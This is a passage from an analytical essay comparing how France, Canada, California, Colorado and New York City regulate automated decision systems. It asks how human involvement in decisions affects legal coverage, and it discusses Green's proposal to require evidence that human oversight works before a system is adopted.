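However, the penalty still depends on whether a human took part. Since July 2020, a fully automated administrative decision has been void if it doesn't mention the algorithm. If an official took part, the omission doesn't automatically void the decision, so an authority risks less by leaving the notice out.

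The rules don't cover private lenders or employers, and authorities can withhold information for reasons such as national security. Legislators made another exception for Parcoursup, France's national platform for university admissions. Many universities used their own algorithms to sort applications before a committee decided, and the exception meant they didn't have to disclose these algorithms to individual applicants. In April 2020 the Constitutional Council upheld the exception, on condition that each institution publish its criteria after admissions and state how far it had used an algorithm. The committee's involvement was part of the argument for secrecy, which shows that human involvement can weaken a rule even when the rule isn't limited to "solely" automated decisions.

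### Canada's sliding scale

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making binds most federal departments and covers systems that assist officials as well as those that replace them. Before using a system, the department fills in a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which produces a score and an impact level from I to IV. Level I is for brief, easily reversed effects, and level IV is for irreversible ones.

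The duties increase with the level. They include outside review, notice to the people affected, explanations and staff training. At levels I and II the system may decide without direct human involvement. At levels III and IV, which cover the most serious decisions, a human must make the final decision and the other duties still apply. Adding an official therefore doesn't take a system out of the directive.

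Departments have an incentive to get a lower level. The boundary between levels II and III is a score of 50%, and a department that has taken enough steps to reduce risk gets a 15% deduction. A system that scores 58% then drops below the boundary, and a human no longer has to make the final decision. The deduction is reasonable if the steps work, but the department answers the questions about its own system. The directive requires departments to publish their assessments, which at least lets outsiders challenge the answers.

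Green's criticism of human oversight also applies to the directive, which relies on an official to make the final decision at the levels where mistakes do the most harm. That official can still follow the system every time.

### California and Colorado

On 1 January 2027, two American states will start applying very different tests for which automated systems they regulate. California's regulations cover a system only if it replaces or "substantially" replaces human decision-making. They define this as using the system's output to make a significant decision without human involvement, so the test is close to "solely" despite the word "substantially". An earlier draft also covered tools that "substantially facilitate" human decisions, but the state's privacy agency dropped those words in 2025, much as the EU's legislators had dropped "predominantly".

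California's binding rules define human involvement, but the GDPR does not. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC* that the reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision on that basis. Looking only at the score is therefore not enough. However, a clerk who reads the whole file probably meets the definition even if they always agree with the score, and the applicant then has none of the rights that apply to automated decisions.

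If the rules apply, the business must tell people beforehand how the system works and what part any human plays. It must then let them opt out or appeal to a reviewer who can overturn the decision. Exceptions include some hiring and admissions tools that work as intended and don't unlawfully discriminate. Companies with revenue below about $28 million a year are exempt from the rules unless they handle the data of at least 100,000 consumers or households or earn most of their revenue from selling or sharing data.

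Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 and replaced it before it took effect. The new law drops the requirement for impact assessments, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026). The state's separate privacy rules partly fill the gap. As of September 2024, the Colorado Department of Law's *Colorado Privacy Act Rules* required an assessment of risky profiling whether the processing was solely automated, human-reviewed or human-involved.

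Coverage under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) depends on whether an automated system's output "materially influences" a decision about matters such as jobs, housing, credit or public benefits. The output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring people. CCIA (2026), a technology industry association, complains that this threshold is much lower than California's.

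California's and Colorado's laws would apply differently to the British recruitment tool that marked candidates green, amber or red. Under California's test, the red candidates get the rights because the manager only glances at them and analyses nothing, but the amber candidates whose answers she reads do not. In Colorado, both groups could claim protection because the colour probably influenced their rejections.

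A person in Colorado who is refused must receive a plain description of the system's role within 30 days. She can have incorrect data corrected and ask for human review, which the statute defines unusually well. The reviewer needs training, authority to override the decision, and information about the system's limitations and the main factors behind its output. The reviewer must also consider the relevant primary evidence available and must not "default to the system output". In our example, the reviewer might have to look at the original loan agreement behind the unpaid debt, which would show another person's date of birth.

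But the organisation has to offer this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", which a lender with thousands of refusals will be tempted to interpret in its own favour. The law firm Seyfarth reports that the state's proposed rules list factors for judging what is reasonable and presume that review is reasonable in some cases. The statute also excludes activities related to fraud-prevention technology, so it might not cover a system like the one Michigan used when it wrongly accused unemployed people of fraud.

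### Who has to show that the score mattered

Colorado's trigger raises the same problem of proof as the SCHUFA judgment. The state's draft rules address it with a presumption. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, describes the 6 October version, which presumes material influence if the output concerned the person, was reviewed by the decision-maker, and was consistent with the outcome. In an example from Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions*, the presumption applies to a recruiter who looks at a ranked list and hires from the top.

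Crenshaw, writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, objects that the presumption confuses correlation with causation. Crenshaw argues that it covers even a careful reviewer who independently reaches the same answer as an accurate tool, which gives employers less reason to pay for careful review. The presumption does cover such reviewers. If a bank's clerk reviews 1,000 refusals and overturns 20, the presumption covers the other 980, including any that she would have refused without the program.

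The presumption does not make those refusals unlawful, which weakens the objection. It only requires the bank to give the applicants an explanation and a chance to correct mistakes, which is a small burden when the refusal was sound. The draft also lets the bank rebut the presumption with evidence such as an independent review of substantial information, and the bank has the files to show what the clerk did.

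That rebuttal brings back part of the problem with Article 22. A reviewer who only signs off on a decision can't take it outside Colorado's law, but one who studies the file might, and our applicant would then lose her rights. Giving rights to everyone refused after a score was used would avoid this, but the attorney general has little room to do so because the statute requires that the output affect the outcome.

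The Colorado Department of Law's draft *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (August 2026) would also require organisations to describe the role of any human reviewer. One of its model notices, addressed to a student, reads "a human reviewer verified the outcome of the decision". The student can't tell from this whether the reviewer spent twenty minutes on her application or two seconds. Under a more demanding provision, an organisation that can't explain how its system influenced a decision would not comply, so a bank couldn't plead ignorance about a score it had bought.

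The state has since revised that draft, and both sides want further changes. The Chamber asks for at least a year to comply and says the state has published no estimate of the costs. The privacy group EPIC and two other organisations want stronger rules. The attorney general must adopt final rules before 1 January 2027, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. The law takes effect that day unless a pending challenge by the AI company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

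Only the attorney general can enforce the statute. If a violation can be fixed, the organisation normally gets 60 days to fix it before he can sue. The legislature gave his department $46,190 for the first year, assuming it would need 0.4 of an extra full-time employee.

### New York City's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, already uses a trigger of this kind. It covers hiring and promotion tools that "substantially assist or replace" discretionary decisions. An employer that uses one must notify candidates, have an independent auditor test the tool for bias every year, and publish a summary of the results. The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups, or how highly it scores them.

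The city's rules narrowed the law to cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions from other factors, including human judgement. If an employer gives a tool's score 40% of the weight, and the interview and references 30% each, the law applies. If it gives the score 33%, the interview 34% and the references 33%, the law doesn't apply, although the score may reject nearly the same people. Many managers use no fixed weights and can truthfully say that they consider everything together.

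Employers decide for themselves whether their tools meet this definition, and they don't have to tell anyone if they decide the tools don't. For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant might. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates.

Some of the other 373 may not have used such a tool, some may have decided that a manager's involvement put their tool outside the definition, and some may have ignored the law. Nobody outside the companies can tell these cases apart, which is why Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance".

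*Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025), an audit by the New York State Comptroller, found that New York City's consumer and worker protection department had not tried very hard to identify companies that broke the law. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The department relied mainly on complaints and had received only two in about two years, which is unsurprising when candidates don't know that a tool scored them.

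Colorado could have the same problem as New York, because organisations there will also make the first judgement about their own systems. Even a broad law protects few people if organisations decide privately whether it covers them and the regulator waits for complaints. An inexpensive fix would be to require every employer that uses a scoring tool to publish either an audit or its reasons for thinking that it doesn't need one. Candidates could then challenge those reasons, and a regulator would know which employers to check.

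### Proving that oversight works before using it

Green proposes a different kind of rule for governments, which he calls institutional oversight. An agency would have to justify a system before adopting it and couldn't count human review as a safeguard until it had evidence that the review worked. None of the policies he surveyed requires such evidence.

The agency would first ask whether to use an algorithm in the decision at all. Green would ban some uses, such as police facial recognition, because greater accuracy or better reviewers wouldn't remove the injustice he sees in them. For other uses, the answer depends on how much discretion the decision requires and how trustworthy the algorithm is. If the decision needs little discretion and rigorous tests support the algorithm, the agency could rely mainly on it, and too much human involvement might make the results worse. If the decision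 needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is unreliable, people should decide without it. In the mixed cases, people should decide unless tests show that the algorithm helps them.

An agency that wants staff to make decisions with an algorithm would then run experiments, first with members of the public, who are quick and cheap to recruit, and later with the staff who would use the system. It could adopt the system only if the results suggested that staff could oversee it as expected and made better decisions with it. It would also need a plan for monitoring staff after adoption, for instance by checking their overrides for racial disparities.

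Finally, the agency would publish its case for the system and seek approval from the public or an elected body. Green bases this step on a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's consent before they use surveillance technology. Seeking approval would make the agency's leaders answer for choosing the system, so it would be harder for them to blame a caseworker when it failed.

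The obvious objection is that testing takes too much staff time. Suppose a welfare office expects a tool to cut wrong decisions from 8% to 6%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that improvement, it would need about 2,550 test decisions made with the tool and as many without it. At five minutes each, these would take 425 hours, or about twelve weeks of one person's time, not counting the work of establishing the correct answers. A national agency could easily spare that time, but a small town might not be able to.

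Towns will find it harder to run such an experiment well than to pay for it. Few town councils employ anyone who can judge the experiment, and the agency running it will often already want the system. Several towns could reduce both problems by sharing one test run by an independent body. They would still need local monitoring, because a tool that works with experienced staff in one office may fail with overworked staff in another. The vendor may also replace the model soon after the test, so someone would have to decide when a new version needs retesting.

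Testing can also hurt people if it delays an algorithm that would make fewer mistakes than the officials it assists. Public approval doesn't guarantee a good choice either, as Flint's rejection of its pipe-locating tool showed. But Green's scheme is meant for high-stakes decisions, and an agency that skips the test can do serious harm, as Michigan did with its false fraud accusations. Requiring tests seems easier to defend than requiring a public vote on every system, at least where many authorities want to use the same tool.

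Such a test would fit into an existing EU procedure. Article 27 of the AI Act will require public bodies, and private companies that assess creditworthiness, to assess how a high-risk system could affect people's fundamental rights before they first use it. They will have to describe their human oversight measures but not show that the measures work. If legislators also required them to report what share of planted errors their reviewers caught in a trial, a bank couldn't comply just by naming the employee who signs its decision letters.
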